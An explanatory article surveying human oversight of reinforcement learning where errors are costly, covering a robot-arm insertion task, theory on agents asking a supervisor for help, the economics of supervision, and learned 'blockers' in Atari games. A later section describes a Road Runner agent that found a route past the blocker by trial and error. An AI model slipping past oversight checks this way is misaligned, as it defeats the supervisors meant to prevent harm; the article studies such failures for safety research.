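# Human oversight of reinforcement learning in real-world settings where mistakes are costly

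## Learning by trial and error where errors cost something

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent improves by trying actions and adjusting to the rewards that follow. In supervised learning, the more common method, people supply the right answer for every example. A reinforcement learner receives only a score and has to discover which actions raise it. The method suits video games well because losing a life does no harm and the game restarts. In a hospital ward or a live computer system, an action tried for the first time can injure a patient or destroy data, and restarting can't undo the harm. One remedy is to let a person block an action, take over the controls, judge the result or stop the run. Research papers call this person an overseer, operator, expert or mentor; the general word is supervisor.

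### A robot arm and a memory card

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot arm to push a memory card into its slot on a computer's motherboard. The arm has to line the card up with narrow openings at both ends of the slot and then press it down with the right force, because too little leaves the card sticking out and slightly too much tilts it in the gripper.

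The *state* is the information the agent has at one moment, which here consists of the images from two cameras on the arm's wrist, the position and velocity of the tool, and the forces acting on it. The *action* is a motion command with six numbers, three for travel and three for rotation, which the agent issues ten times a second. An attempt lasts at most 100 steps, or ten seconds, after which the arm moves back and starts again. The *reward* comes from an image classifier that the researchers trained beforehand to recognise a fully inserted card, with 97% accuracy. The reward is positive when the classifier detects a fully inserted card and zero otherwise.

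The *policy* is the rule, here a neural network, that turns a state into an action. Training aims for a policy with the highest expected total reward, where each step of delay multiplies the reward by a discount factor, 0.97 in this task. This favours quick insertion. If insertion earns 1 point, a card inserted after 50 steps is worth about 0.22 at the start of the attempt, and one inserted after 100 steps about 0.05.

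Nearly every step earns zero, so the agent needs some way of telling a promising movement from a useless one before the attempt is over. The *value function*, or critic, does this. It is a second network, written Q(s, a), which estimates how much discounted reward will follow if the arm takes action a in state s and then keeps to its policy. After each step, training pulls the estimate towards a target:

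r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, γ the discount factor, s′ the next state and a′ the action the policy would choose there. The step that seats the card has a target of 1. The step before it brings no reward but leads to a state worth 1, so its target is 0.97, and the target one step earlier is 0.94. Over thousands of updates, the value of success spreads backwards from the slot to the starting position, and the policy shifts towards the actions with the highest estimates.

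An arm that always repeated the best movement it had found so far would never find a better one, so it has to *explore* by trying commands whose results are not yet known. The policy does this by drawing each command at random from a bell curve around its current preference. At first that preference is meaningless and the movements are close to arbitrary, which is one reason the arm never inserted the card when Luo and colleagues let it learn without human help.

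An update to Q needs only a record of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, regardless of who chose the action. The agent can therefore learn from its own old attempts or a person's, as well as from what its current policy does. This is called *off-policy learning*. The agent keeps the records in a *replay buffer* and draws its training examples from there. The memory-card system has two buffers, one for human demonstrations and one for the steps of the training run, and draws half of every batch from each. A supervisor's corrections can be stored in the same way, so they protect against mistakes and also give the agent examples to learn from.

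### Why the mistake comes first

Suppose that pressing hard at a slight angle cracks the slot, and that the engineers attach a large penalty to a cracked slot. Until the arm has cracked one, no record in the buffer carries the penalty, so the critic extrapolates its estimate for that movement from other presses, some of which went well. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) argue that, without prior knowledge, a model-free agent will avoid a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action or a similar one. A model-free agent learns values directly and builds no model of how its surroundings work. An agent with a good model might do better, just as chemists avoid certain substances to which no human has ever been exposed. But it would still have to learn the model in safe territory, and the model might not hold elsewhere.

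Cleverer exploration alone cannot guarantee safe learning. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) illustrates this with a thought experiment called "Heaven or Hell". An agent faces two actions, one with unlimited positive reward and the other with unlimited negative reward, and has no information about which is which, so it can only guess. Any guarantee of safe learning must therefore rest on something the agent is given from outside, such as knowledge of the danger, an action known to be harmless or somebody to ask.

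Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can recover from any error, because rewards have a lower bound, the environment resets after each attempt, or the agent can get from any state to any other. Under those assumptions, it is sound to use "optimism under uncertainty", which means treating untested actions as probably good, because later gains make up for early losses. Liaw and Plaut remove the lower bound on rewards. Their agent either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a task policy, for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. They prove that if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough, an agent that always commits on the first round can have an infinite expected loss.

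Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent must keep trying everything, again and again, to be certain of approaching the best possible behaviour in every computable environment. Unless near-perfect reward is available forever, such an agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to cause its own destruction ("incapacitation"). The theorem applies in the limit of infinite time, to agents that rule nothing out in advance, so it doesn't give an accident rate for a factory robot arm. But it weakens the hope that a sufficiently general learner will outgrow the dangers of trial and error.

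The outlook is better when some damage is acceptable. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) adds a yes-or-no damage signal to the learning problem and shows that the agent then identifies all unsafe actions in a finite expected time. This bound is useful when damaged hardware can be replaced, but it is not enough when even one accident is unacceptable.

### Poor actions, catastrophic actions and points of no return

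Saunders and colleagues call an action catastrophic if the supervisor deems it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. Hitting a pedestrian would count as catastrophic for a self-driving car, while driving too slowly as it learns would only be poor performance. Liaw and Plaut use "catastrophe" more narrowly, for an error that cannot be repaired, such as a surgical robot's fatal mistake. The two definitions usually cover the same events, but a supervisor may forbid a reparable error or overlook an irreparable one.

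This distinction matters because a supervisor needs to allow poor actions but prevent damaging ones. If the supervisor prevents every clumsy movement, the agent has little to learn from. The reward may not distinguish the two kinds of action. In the memory-card task, an attempt that misses the slot and one that breaks it would both score zero.

Mistakes also differ in how late they can be prevented. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe *locally avoidable* if a change of course just before the event still prevents it. In the video game Pong, a paddle on the edge of a forbidden zone can move up. Losing a point often can't be prevented so late, because by the time the ball is about to pass the paddle, no movement will reach it, and the decisive error may have happened hundreds of frames earlier. A supervisor with no skill at the game can prevent a locally avoidable catastrophe by recognising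 imminent danger, but preventing the other kind requires understanding where the present situation leads. The researchers limited their own experiments with blocking in Atari games to locally avoidable catastrophes.

Engineers have a stricter version of the same idea. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) defines a state as irrecoverable if nothing bad has happened yet but every possible sequence of actions ends in a violation. Two examples are the robot in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which has stumbled too far to catch itself but has not yet hit the ground, and the car in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024), which is travelling at 80 km/h one metre from the curb. A car that can only brake, at 8 metres per second squared, needs about 31 metres to stop from that speed, so a supervisor who reacts at 20 metres is too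 late to prevent the collision.

The time between the point of no return and the visible harm depends on the domain. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* assumes that a violation follows within a fixed number of steps, so an agent that can look that far ahead can avoid reaching that point. The interval may be longer for a sick patient. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) sets up the learning problem so that a patient's state has a value of exactly −1 when no treatment can prevent the bad outcome, then uses the learned values to flag treatments that lead into such states. Because these values reflect long-term consequences, they can indicate a danger that the next measurement will not show.

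### Where a supervisor can stand

Having a supervisor approve each action before the agent takes it is the safest arrangement, as long as the supervisor can recognise a bad action and the task can be paused for the decision. Saunders and colleagues outline a version in which the system holds back only actions that seem to lead to unfamiliar situations, and a person evaluates them later, without time pressure. Approving every step is impractical for fast machinery. The memory-card arm took some 32,000 steps to train, which is less than an hour of motion at ten steps a second. At 0.8 seconds per judgement, the average that Saunders and colleagues measured for a person watching Pong, approval alone would take about seven hours, with the arm stopped between commands.

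For continuous motion, therefore, the agent usually acts by default and the supervisor intervenes when something looks wrong. In *SHaRe-RL* (2025), a system for industrial assembly, the operator's hand movements replace the policy's commands for as long as the operator holds down a button. The agent does not have to slow down, but safety depends on someone noticing problems in time, so this approach is better suited to locally avoidable mistakes.

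Other supervisors guide the agent without taking control of it. The survey *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists advice on what to do next, ratings of what the agent has just done, and comparisons between two pieces of behaviour, a method used in training ChatGPT. Judging behaviour afterwards can cover actions that no one could assess in real time, and it changes what the agent does later. But it cannot undo an action already taken, so it cannot prevent the first catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues combine intervention with feedback. Their supervisor replaces a catastrophic action before it reaches the environment and penalises the agent for attempting it, so the agent learns from the attempt without causing harm.

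The crudest way to intervene is to stop the whole run. This doesn't require anyone to identify which action was wrong, but it often happens after the damage is done. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, had posted thousands of offensive tweets before the company took it down. Stopping also assumes that standing still is safe, which is true for most robot arms but not for a car in the fast lane. After stopping a run, engineers can rewrite the reward and start again, but as *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, each round requires a complete training run. Intervening during training amounts to correcting the reward as the agent learns.

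### During training and after deployment

During training, the agent explores on purpose and makes frequent errors. Its policy changes from hour to hour, and a supervisor's interventions can feed straight into the next update. Luo and colleagues intervened often at the start and less as the arm improved. After deployment, engineers typically freeze the policy or update it only occasionally, and exploration stops. The supervisor then mostly guards against distribution shift, meaning situations unlike those in which the agent learned. An intervention at this stage protects the patient or the machine even if no one uses it for training.

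Legal oversight duties mostly concern systems in use. The European Union's AI Act treats human oversight as a primary way to reduce risk. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the Act requires that people be able to watch for anomalies, resist over-reliance, interpret the system's output, and override or reverse that output. When software agents ask for approval as they work, part of this oversight falls to their users, who may not see it as a job.

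The two phases are becoming less distinct. Sirius, a robot system described in *UniIntervene++* (2026), treats takeovers during deployment both as examples of the right action and as evidence of how far people trust the robot, and reweights the collected experience before the next update. This requires good records. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends storing the policy's original command, the command after safety filtering, the human's change, what the machine actually did, and the reason for the intervention and its outcome.

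### Doing without a supervisor

Engineers have other ways to prevent harmful mistakes. An agent can crash in simulation without damaging anything, but Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023), in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, consider discrepancies between simulated and real environments inevitable, and Saunders and colleagues doubt that anyone can simulate people accurately enough for many of the tasks where safety matters most. Imitating recorded demonstrations lets the agent skip the erratic early phase of learning. Any deviation from the demonstrator can still lead to unsafe actions, though, and later reinforcement learning can bring dangerous behaviour back. Imitation may also fail to teach the task well: policies trained only to copy 200 demonstrations inserted the memory card in 12% to 27% of trials, depending on the method.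 Hard-coded limits check every command, however long training runs. They remove unsafe actions from the choice (masking), swap them for safe ones (replacement) or shift them to the nearest safe one (projection). But somebody must know in advance what counts as unsafe, and several of the methods that Gu and colleagues review also need an accurate model of the robot or a set of starting states already known to be safe. Luo and colleagues gave their arm a low-level controller that keeps contact with the motherboard gentle, but it doesn't prevent the arm from pushing the card into the wrong slot.

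*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) uses a separate safety policy, trained beforehand, to guide the agent's exploration. The remaining failures came mainly from regions where the safety policy had received little training. Liaw and Plaut propose that an agent without a supervisor should do nothing when an input is too far from what it knows. Their method works only if doing nothing is safe and enough inputs are familiar for the agent to learn from. They prove that when every input is far from what the agent knows, no algorithm can be sure of learning when to act, and the agent's best course is to abstain every time.

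## When a learner needs a person to ask

If an action is safe 99.99% of the time and an agent takes it 10,000 times, the chance that nothing goes wrong is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For that chance to be 99%, the risk of each action would have to be about one in a million.

Most learning theory judges an agent by its *regret*, the gap between the reward it collects while learning and the reward a reference policy would have collected. The agent succeeds if its regret per step shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in its first million. Its error rate has dropped from 1% to 0.1%, so it is learning well by this standard, but if each error kills a patient, 1,000 patients have died.

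### A model that counts survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the average with the chance of surviving the whole run. At each step the agent observes a situation and either acts or asks the supervisor, who shows what they would do. Each action has a payoff between 0 and 1, which is the probability that it avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of all the payoffs is the probability of getting through the run, and the agent's goal is to make it as large as possible. Regret becomes the difference between two products:

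regret = (m₁ × m₂ × … × m_T) − (a₁ × a₂ × … × a_T)

Here T is the number of steps, m₁ is the payoff of the supervisor's choice at the first step, and a₁ is the payoff of the agent's action at that step. If the supervisor would survive the run with probability 0.99 and the agent with probability 0.95, the regret is 0.04.

As the length of the run, T, grows, a good algorithm has to bring both its total regret and the share of steps on which it asks towards zero. A longer run can carry less total risk because the designer fixes the length in advance and makes the agent more cautious for longer runs.

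The agent never observes its payoffs. A nurse can see whether a dose harmed a patient, but nobody can observe a 0.01% risk of harm. The agent therefore learns only from the supervisor's answers, and it can learn about a dangerous action without trying it.

Low regret means only that the agent is nearly as safe as the supervisor. If the supervisor will eventually cause a disaster, even a reckless agent will have low regret over a long run. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no supervisor is available who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

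### Why occasional questions can fail

Their first theorem shows that if an agent asks the supervisor on an ever smaller share of steps, then in the worst case its regret approaches 1, meaning the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the supervisor would certainly have avoided. This is true even if the situations arrive at random and the agent knows the whole sequence beforehand.

In the proof, situations are points on a line from 0 to 1, which is divided into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other slightly risky, and learning which is safe in one section doesn't help in the others. An agent that can ask far fewer questions than there are sections has to guess in most of them. Payoffs can change only gradually along the line, so a wrong guess does less harm in a narrow section than in a wide one. The proof therefore needs many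 more sections than questions, but many fewer sections than steps.

As a hypothetical example of how risk accumulates, suppose an agent has a million steps, 1,000 questions and 30,000 sections, and the payoff of an action differs between two situations by no more than the distance between them. Each wrong guess then carries at most a one in 60,000 risk of disaster. But the agent has no information about at least 29,000 sections and guesses wrong about half the time there, so it has about a 2% chance of finishing the run without a disaster.

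### What makes occasional questions enough

The agent can do better if two conditions hold. The first, *local generalization*, requires that an action the supervisor chose in one situation be almost as safe in a similar situation as what the supervisor would choose there. Formally, the two payoffs differ by at most L times the distance between the situations, for some fixed number L. This condition isn't sufficient by itself, because the worst case above satisfies it.

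The other condition is that the supervisor's policy belongs to a known set of policies that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. Plaut and colleagues use two standard measures of how hard a set is to learn. The first, the *VC dimension*, is the largest number of situations for which the set contains a policy matching every possible combination of answers. For example, a set might contain every policy that brakes when the car ahead is closer than some threshold. No policy in this set brakes at 50 metres but not at 20, so the set cannot match every combination of answers for any two distances, and its VC dimension is 1. In the worst case above, every section needs its own answer, so the VC dimension equals the number of sections and grows without limit.

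The *Littlestone dimension* is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best learner by choosing each situation after seeing how the last one went. For the braking drivers, it is infinite if distance is continuous, because the opponent can always pick a distance inside the range where the threshold might still lie. The positive theorem requires either a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension and situations that are not too concentrated in any small region. The second option rules out an opponent who aims at an exact distance.

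Under these conditions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose total regret and rate of asking both approach zero. It assigns a weight to each candidate policy, questions the supervisor at random moments, and lowers the weights of policies that would have answered differently, which limits the number of wrong actions. Before acting, the algorithm also finds the most similar earlier situation in which the supervisor chose the same action, and it asks the supervisor if that situation is not similar enough. This limits the harm of any one wrong action because, under local generalization, an action the supervisor chose in a similar situation cannot be much worse than the right one. The expected harm is then at most the number of wrong actions multiplied by a small limit on the harm from each.

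Without local generalization, one wrong action could be fatal, so the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general, even with a finite VC dimension and well-spread situations.

### From survival to reward

An agent that avoids disaster may still do its job badly. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also have to earn reward, where actions can have permanent effects and the environment never resets. The agent starts with no experience of its environment and may never encounter the same state twice.

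Regret here is the difference in total reward between two separate histories, one in which the supervisor acts throughout and one in which the agent does. Suppose the supervisor's first action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, while the agent's leads to a state that gives 0. The agent's regret over T steps is then T − 1. Some earlier definitions compare the supervisor's and agent's actions only in the states the agent reaches. Under those definitions the agent has almost no regret, because every action in the bad state gives the same reward.

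The agent can fall behind by ending up in worse states or by choosing worse actions in the states it reaches. The researchers show that these two losses add up to at most T + 1 times the agent's regret in the catastrophe problem, when that regret is measured as a sum of risks instead of a product. Roughly, one irreversible error can lose the agent up to one unit of reward per step for the rest of the run. If the total risk of such errors shrinks as T grows, the expected loss grows more slowly than T, and the loss per step approaches zero. The researchers believe this is the first such guarantee for an infinite number of states.

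The number of questions remains a serious obstacle. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the upper bound on the share of steps with a question shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Leaving out constants, the bound for a run of a million steps is about 3% when n is 1 and about 53% when n is 10. With n equal to 10, the bound reaches 1% only after 10⁴⁴ steps. An agent might need fewer questions in practice, but a robot that works from camera images needs far more than ten numbers to describe its situation. The researchers say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest starting with recorded data, so that the supervisor doesn't have to cover every region of the space by answering questions.

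### Agents that weigh possible worlds

Other researchers have the agent use *Bayesian inference* to decide when to ask. The agent starts with a list of ways the world might work, gives each a probability, and updates the probabilities as it observes what happens.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) starts from a problem much like "Heaven or Hell", in which one of two actions leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever. The agent can safely find out which action that is by letting a supervisor act. Kosoy assumes that the supervisor never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best action. Any action the supervisor takes in a state is therefore evidence that the action is safe there.

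Kosoy's agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, the agent checks its remaining hypotheses, and it lets the supervisor decide if any of them implies that the supervisor would never take that action in the current state. As the agent drops hypotheses that become too improbable, fewer actions are in doubt.

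This agent can end up better than its supervisor, who may rarely make good decisions, whereas Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent will match its supervisor. It also asks fewer questions, and the bound on their number grows only tenfold when the planning horizon becomes 10,000 times longer. But the guarantee covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and the hypotheses must include the true world. Other things being equal, multiplying the number of hypotheses by 100 raises the bounds on both regret and questions at least a thousandfold.

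*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows a far larger class of worlds, including ones in which the right action depends on everything that has happened so far. The agent keeps just enough of its most probable models of the world for their combined probability to exceed a chosen level, such as 95%. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case reward across those models.

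Suppose a robot arm has three models with probabilities of 90%, 7% and 3%, and only the third predicts that a hard press will crack the part. At a level of 95%, the agent keeps the first two, which total 97%, and ignores the danger. At 98%, it keeps all three and avoids the press if it has a better option. To decide whether to ask for help, the agent randomly draws one belief about the world and one about the supervisor. It asks if the pair suggests that the supervisor would do clearly better than the agent's own worst-case estimate. It also asks when every option has a worst case of zero reward.

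Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the supervisor and that its probability of asking falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause any event within a broad class, even if nobody has told it to avoid that event. For any such event, the agent's models include a world that is identical to the real one until the event happens and gives no reward afterwards. Until the event happens, every observation fits both worlds equally well, so no evidence can rule out the world without later reward. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore continues to take that world into account and expects no reward from causing the event.

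This covers disasters that nobody could have described in advance, but it also covers welcome novelties, such as an untried treatment. The required pessimism can also be extreme. If the agent initially assigns the true world a probability of 0.1%, and the bleak version one hundredth of that, the theorem gives 99% assurance only at a pessimism level of 99.99999%. Cohen and Hutter note that a long initial period of supervised action would raise the probability the agent assigns to the true world. However, nobody can compute the agent's beliefs for a realistic class of worlds, and the performance results hold only in the limit, with no estimate of how long the agent needs.

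### Where the assumptions strain

All these theorems rely on a supervisor who can act safely, which is easier than recognising danger in what a machine does. Cohen and Hutter warn that a person we would trust to avoid disaster may still fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to one, because it is too complex. For example, an operator may run a chemical plant safely for decades and still not see that an unusual series of valve settings is leading to an accident. The guarantees therefore apply more directly to a supervisor who takes over a decision than to one who watches the machine and vetoes its actions.

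In the models, the person's answer also arrives before anything changes. An agent that cannot safely wait for an answer has to ask while it can still avoid the mistake, perhaps when the situation still looks ordinary. The theorems do not establish how much earlier it should ask.

Similarity is harder still. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. But if the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a description that recorded only size would place two very different cases close together. Plaut and colleagues argue that a better description would place them far apart, and that the agent needs only to measure the distance to earlier cases, without knowing the description itself. However, their proof requires perfect measurement, which they compare to having a flawless detector of unfamiliar inputs, and no one has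 built such a detector.

An agent that decides when to ask for help can ask too late. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. If the coin is always at the end of the level during training, an agent can learn to run to the end and ignore the coin. Asking for help consistently improved performance, but methods that relied on the agent's internal state asked only after the agent had made mistakes. Further tests suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin. If so, moving the coin would not make the situation seem less familiar to the agent. The result comes from one game and one training algorithm, so it doesn't show that every test of novelty will fail, but it is evidence against assuming that an agent will notice whatever matters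 to its supervisor.

### When watching pays

The theorems limit how often an agent asks without putting a price on the supervisor's time. A simple expected-loss rule can do that. Watching pays when

p × c × D > A

where p is the chance of harm if nobody watches, c the chance that the supervisor catches the harm and prevents it, D the loss if it happens, and A the cost of the supervisor's attention. This rule and the figures below are illustrations and don't come from the theorems.

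Consider a robot arm learning to insert a part into a slot that costs $150 to replace. Early in training it breaks the slot in one attempt out of 50, and a supervisor would prevent 70% of the breakages. Watching saves an average of 0.02 × 0.7 × $150 = $2.10 per attempt. If the supervisor earns $30 an hour and an attempt takes 20 seconds, the supervisor's time costs about 17 cents per attempt, so watching is worthwhile. Once the arm breaks a slot only once in 2,000 attempts, watching saves about 5 cents per attempt, which is less than it costs. The break-even point is about one breakage in 630 attempts.

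Asking for supervision on only some attempts can still save money after that point. Suppose 5% of the trained arm's attempts are unfamiliar and 80% of the breakages occur in them. Watching one of these saves 84 cents, while watching any other attempt saves about one cent. A supervisor who comes only when the arm asks is worth the cost if the arm can detect which attempts are unfamiliar. An intervention early in training is also worth more than the rule implies, because a learner can use the same correction in many later attempts.

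The loss is much larger when a mistake harms a patient. A system that sets drug doses might make a seriously harmful choice once in 10,000 doses, with a loss of $1 million each time. If a clinician checks every dose and catches half of the harmful ones, checking saves an average of $50 per dose and costs $3, for two minutes of the clinician's time at $90 an hour. But checking costs more than it saves if the clinician catches fewer than 3% of the harmful doses, for example because the harm comes from a combination of doses that each look normal. The system would then need a different safeguard, or it shouldn't be in use.

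Mistaken interventions add about $20 per dose to the cost if the clinician wrongly changes one good dose in 100 and each mistake causes $2,000 of harm. Checking is still worthwhile at these figures, but it would not be if only one in 25,000 of the system's choices were harmful.

The rule only compares supervision with no supervision, so it can favour a supervisor even when the remaining risk is unacceptable. Over 10,000 doses, the unsupervised system has a 37% chance of causing no serious harm. A clinician who catches half of the harmful doses raises that chance to only 61%. To reach 99%, the clinician would have to catch 99 of every 100 harmful doses.

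## Blocking dangerous actions before they happen

No person can check every action of an agent that takes 100 million steps to learn its task. In 2017, Saunders and colleagues proposed Human Intervention RL, in which a person blocks catastrophic actions at the start of training and a program trained on the person's decisions then takes over the blocking. The Future of Humanity Institute, which supported the work, compares the supervisor to the safety driver in a self-driving car, who watches the road and takes control when an accident looks imminent.

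### From a supervisor to a blocker

At each step, the agent proposes an action, and the supervisor either allows it or blocks it. If the supervisor blocks it, a safe action is taken instead and the agent receives a penalty in place of the reward. How the agent adapts depends on its learning algorithm.

Each step also yields a labelled example consisting of s, a and whether the supervisor blocked the action. After a few hours, the researchers pause the run and train the *blocker*, a classifier that predicts from s and a whether the supervisor would have blocked the action. Once the blocker does well on examples held back from its training, it replaces the supervisor and checks every later action. In the experiments, two of the researchers supervised for about four hours per game, with the game slowed down so they could keep up. The blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours with the game at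 full speed.

A blocked action needs a replacement. In Pong, the replacement was always "up". In Space Invaders, it was the agent's chosen move without the shot. Road Runner has no move that is always safe, so the agent had to choose again until the blocker allowed an action. The blocker always allowed the action it rated least dangerous, so the agent was never left without a move. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2018) describes another approach, by Hilleli and El-Yaniv, in which a policy trained on human demonstrations takes over when a classifier detects an unsafe state. With a moving robot, the supervisor may have to steer for several seconds instead of replacing a single command.

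The blocker scores each proposed action from 0 to 1 and stops any that scores above a chosen threshold. Suppose that 1,000 proposed actions include 6 catastrophic ones. With a threshold of 0.5, a blocker might stop 5 of the 6, along with 10 safe actions. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 might stop all 6, but also 150 safe actions. A needless block wastes one move and gives the agent an undeserved penalty, while a missed catastrophe defeats the purpose of the scheme. Saunders and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a very low threshold and raising it only until the agent can learn the task.

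### Three Atari games

Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the researchers treated certain events as catastrophes and forbade them. In Pong, the agent's paddle must not enter a zone at the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot the barriers that protect it. In Road Runner, where a coyote chases a bird, the bird must not die on the first level. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 of these catastrophes in each game.

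Under Human Intervention RL, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell 50-fold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, but at the lower rate the agent would still die about 1,600 times in 16 million frames.

The Pong blocker also stopped every attempt by other agents to enter the forbidden zone, including one with a different learning algorithm and one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering it. Engineers could therefore train a blocker once and reuse it with different agents, at least when the danger looks as simple and uniform as it does in Pong.

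### Why a penalty was not enough

Saunders and colleagues compared their scheme with a simpler one in which the agent receives the penalty but nobody blocks the action. A large enough penalty might teach this agent to avoid catastrophes after causing a few. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty exceeded the most reward the agent could earn in an episode, so a catastrophe could never be worthwhile. The agent caused far fewer catastrophes than one without oversight, but the rate did not seem to be heading for zero in any of the three games.

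The researchers traced the problem in Pong to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses something it has learned while learning something else. Once the agent avoids the forbidden zone, its recent experience contains no penalties. Because the network uses the same weights in every situation, updates that improve its play elsewhere can make it more likely to enter the zone again. Eventually the agent enters, receives the penalty and relearns to avoid the zone.

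A random choice of actions could also explain the repeated catastrophes, because even an unlikely action comes up sooner or later. To separate the two explanations, the researchers took an agent trained with blocking and counted how often it tried to enter the zone with learning on or off, and when it chose actions randomly or always took the most probable one.

| Attempts per 1,000 episodes | Learning on | Learning off |
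|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12 | 3 |
| Most probable action | 79 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not reduce the agent's attempts at catastrophic actions while it was still learning. The attempts became rarer only when learning stopped. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action fluctuated between one in a billion and 30%.

The test covers one game and one algorithm, A3C, which learns from recent steps and has no replay buffer. A learner that keeps old penalties in a buffer might forget less. The Space Invaders agent had such a buffer and still caused catastrophes, but its algorithm clipped every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty was too small for a fair comparison. The Pong result is a good reason to keep the blocker running after an agent appears safe, at least if the agent is still learning.

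### The agent that found a gap

The first Road Runner blocker failed. Agents in this game often discover that dying at the right moment lets them repeat part of the first level, where they earn more points than on the second. The blocker stopped the usual version of this trick, and deaths were rare for a long time, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The agent had learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right corner and wait there for the coyote. This scene looked different from the examples in the blocker's training set, and the blocker did not intervene.

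The agent got past the blocker by trial and error, without knowing about it or aiming to defeat it. The agent tried many ways of dying, the blocker stopped the ones it detected, and the reward reinforced the one that got through. A blocker that misses one catastrophe in 1,000 at random is therefore safer than one that always misses the same rare kind, because an agent can learn to cause that kind repeatedly if it brings reward.

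The researchers checked the 20,000 frames in the training set and found labelling mistakes. They spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the blocker, and the average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. So most of the earlier deaths came from human labelling mistakes. The remaining deaths show that the corrected examples still did not cover every kind of danger.

### What the labels cost

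The supervisor has to watch until the blocker has enough examples of catastrophes. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time this takes as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the supervisor's average time per observation, ρ the number of observations for every catastrophe the agent attempts, and N the number of attempted catastrophes the blocker needs to see. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

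The ratio of 166 was low because the untrained agent kept heading for the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames it had learned to stay away, and the ratio rose to about 100,000. If the supervisor had started with an agent this careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days without a break. Training the blocker takes more human time when the agent is safer, because the supervisor spends nearly all of that time confirming that safe actions are safe. Starting from a policy that imitates people has the same drawback.

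An agent can also become careful in one place before it has visited others. The Space Invaders agent begins each episode on the left. After the supervisor had blocked its shots at the left barrier, it stayed beside that barrier and didn't go under the other two for many episodes. The researchers estimated that collecting examples for all three barriers would have taken them 70 hours. They solved the problem by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right.

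In larger environments, the dangers may be far apart. The game Montezuma's Revenge has many rooms with ledges to fall from, and the researchers estimated that agents of the time might need 100 million frames to reach them all, which would take a person at least a year to watch. One of their remedies is an agent that seeks out catastrophes while a supervisor is there to block them. Another is to let the supervisor rest while the agent is in familiar situations, which again requires a flawless detector of unfamiliar ones.

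Showing that a blocker is reliable can take even more labels than training it. If a blocker stops 120 out of 120 new catastrophic attempts, its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.5%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a miss rate above one in 1,000 requires about 3,000 attempts without a miss. At Pong's early ratio of 166, collecting that many attempts would take about 111 hours of labelling.

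### Letting a model meet the danger

An agent that can predict the results of its actions needs less real experience, and so less supervision. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) trained a network to predict the next state and reward in two small grid worlds. The agent generated random sequences of actions, used the network to estimate their rewards, and took the first action of the best sequence. A person blocked bad actions for at most 1,000 steps before an automated blocker took over. Successful runs then served as training examples for a model-free policy.

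In a grid with a fire, the model-based agent with a blocker caused 7 catastrophes during training, while a model-free agent with a blocker caused 54. In a grid where the danger was water, the numbers were 22 and 157. Much of the difference came from the model, because even without a blocker the model-based agent caused fewer catastrophes than the model-free agent.

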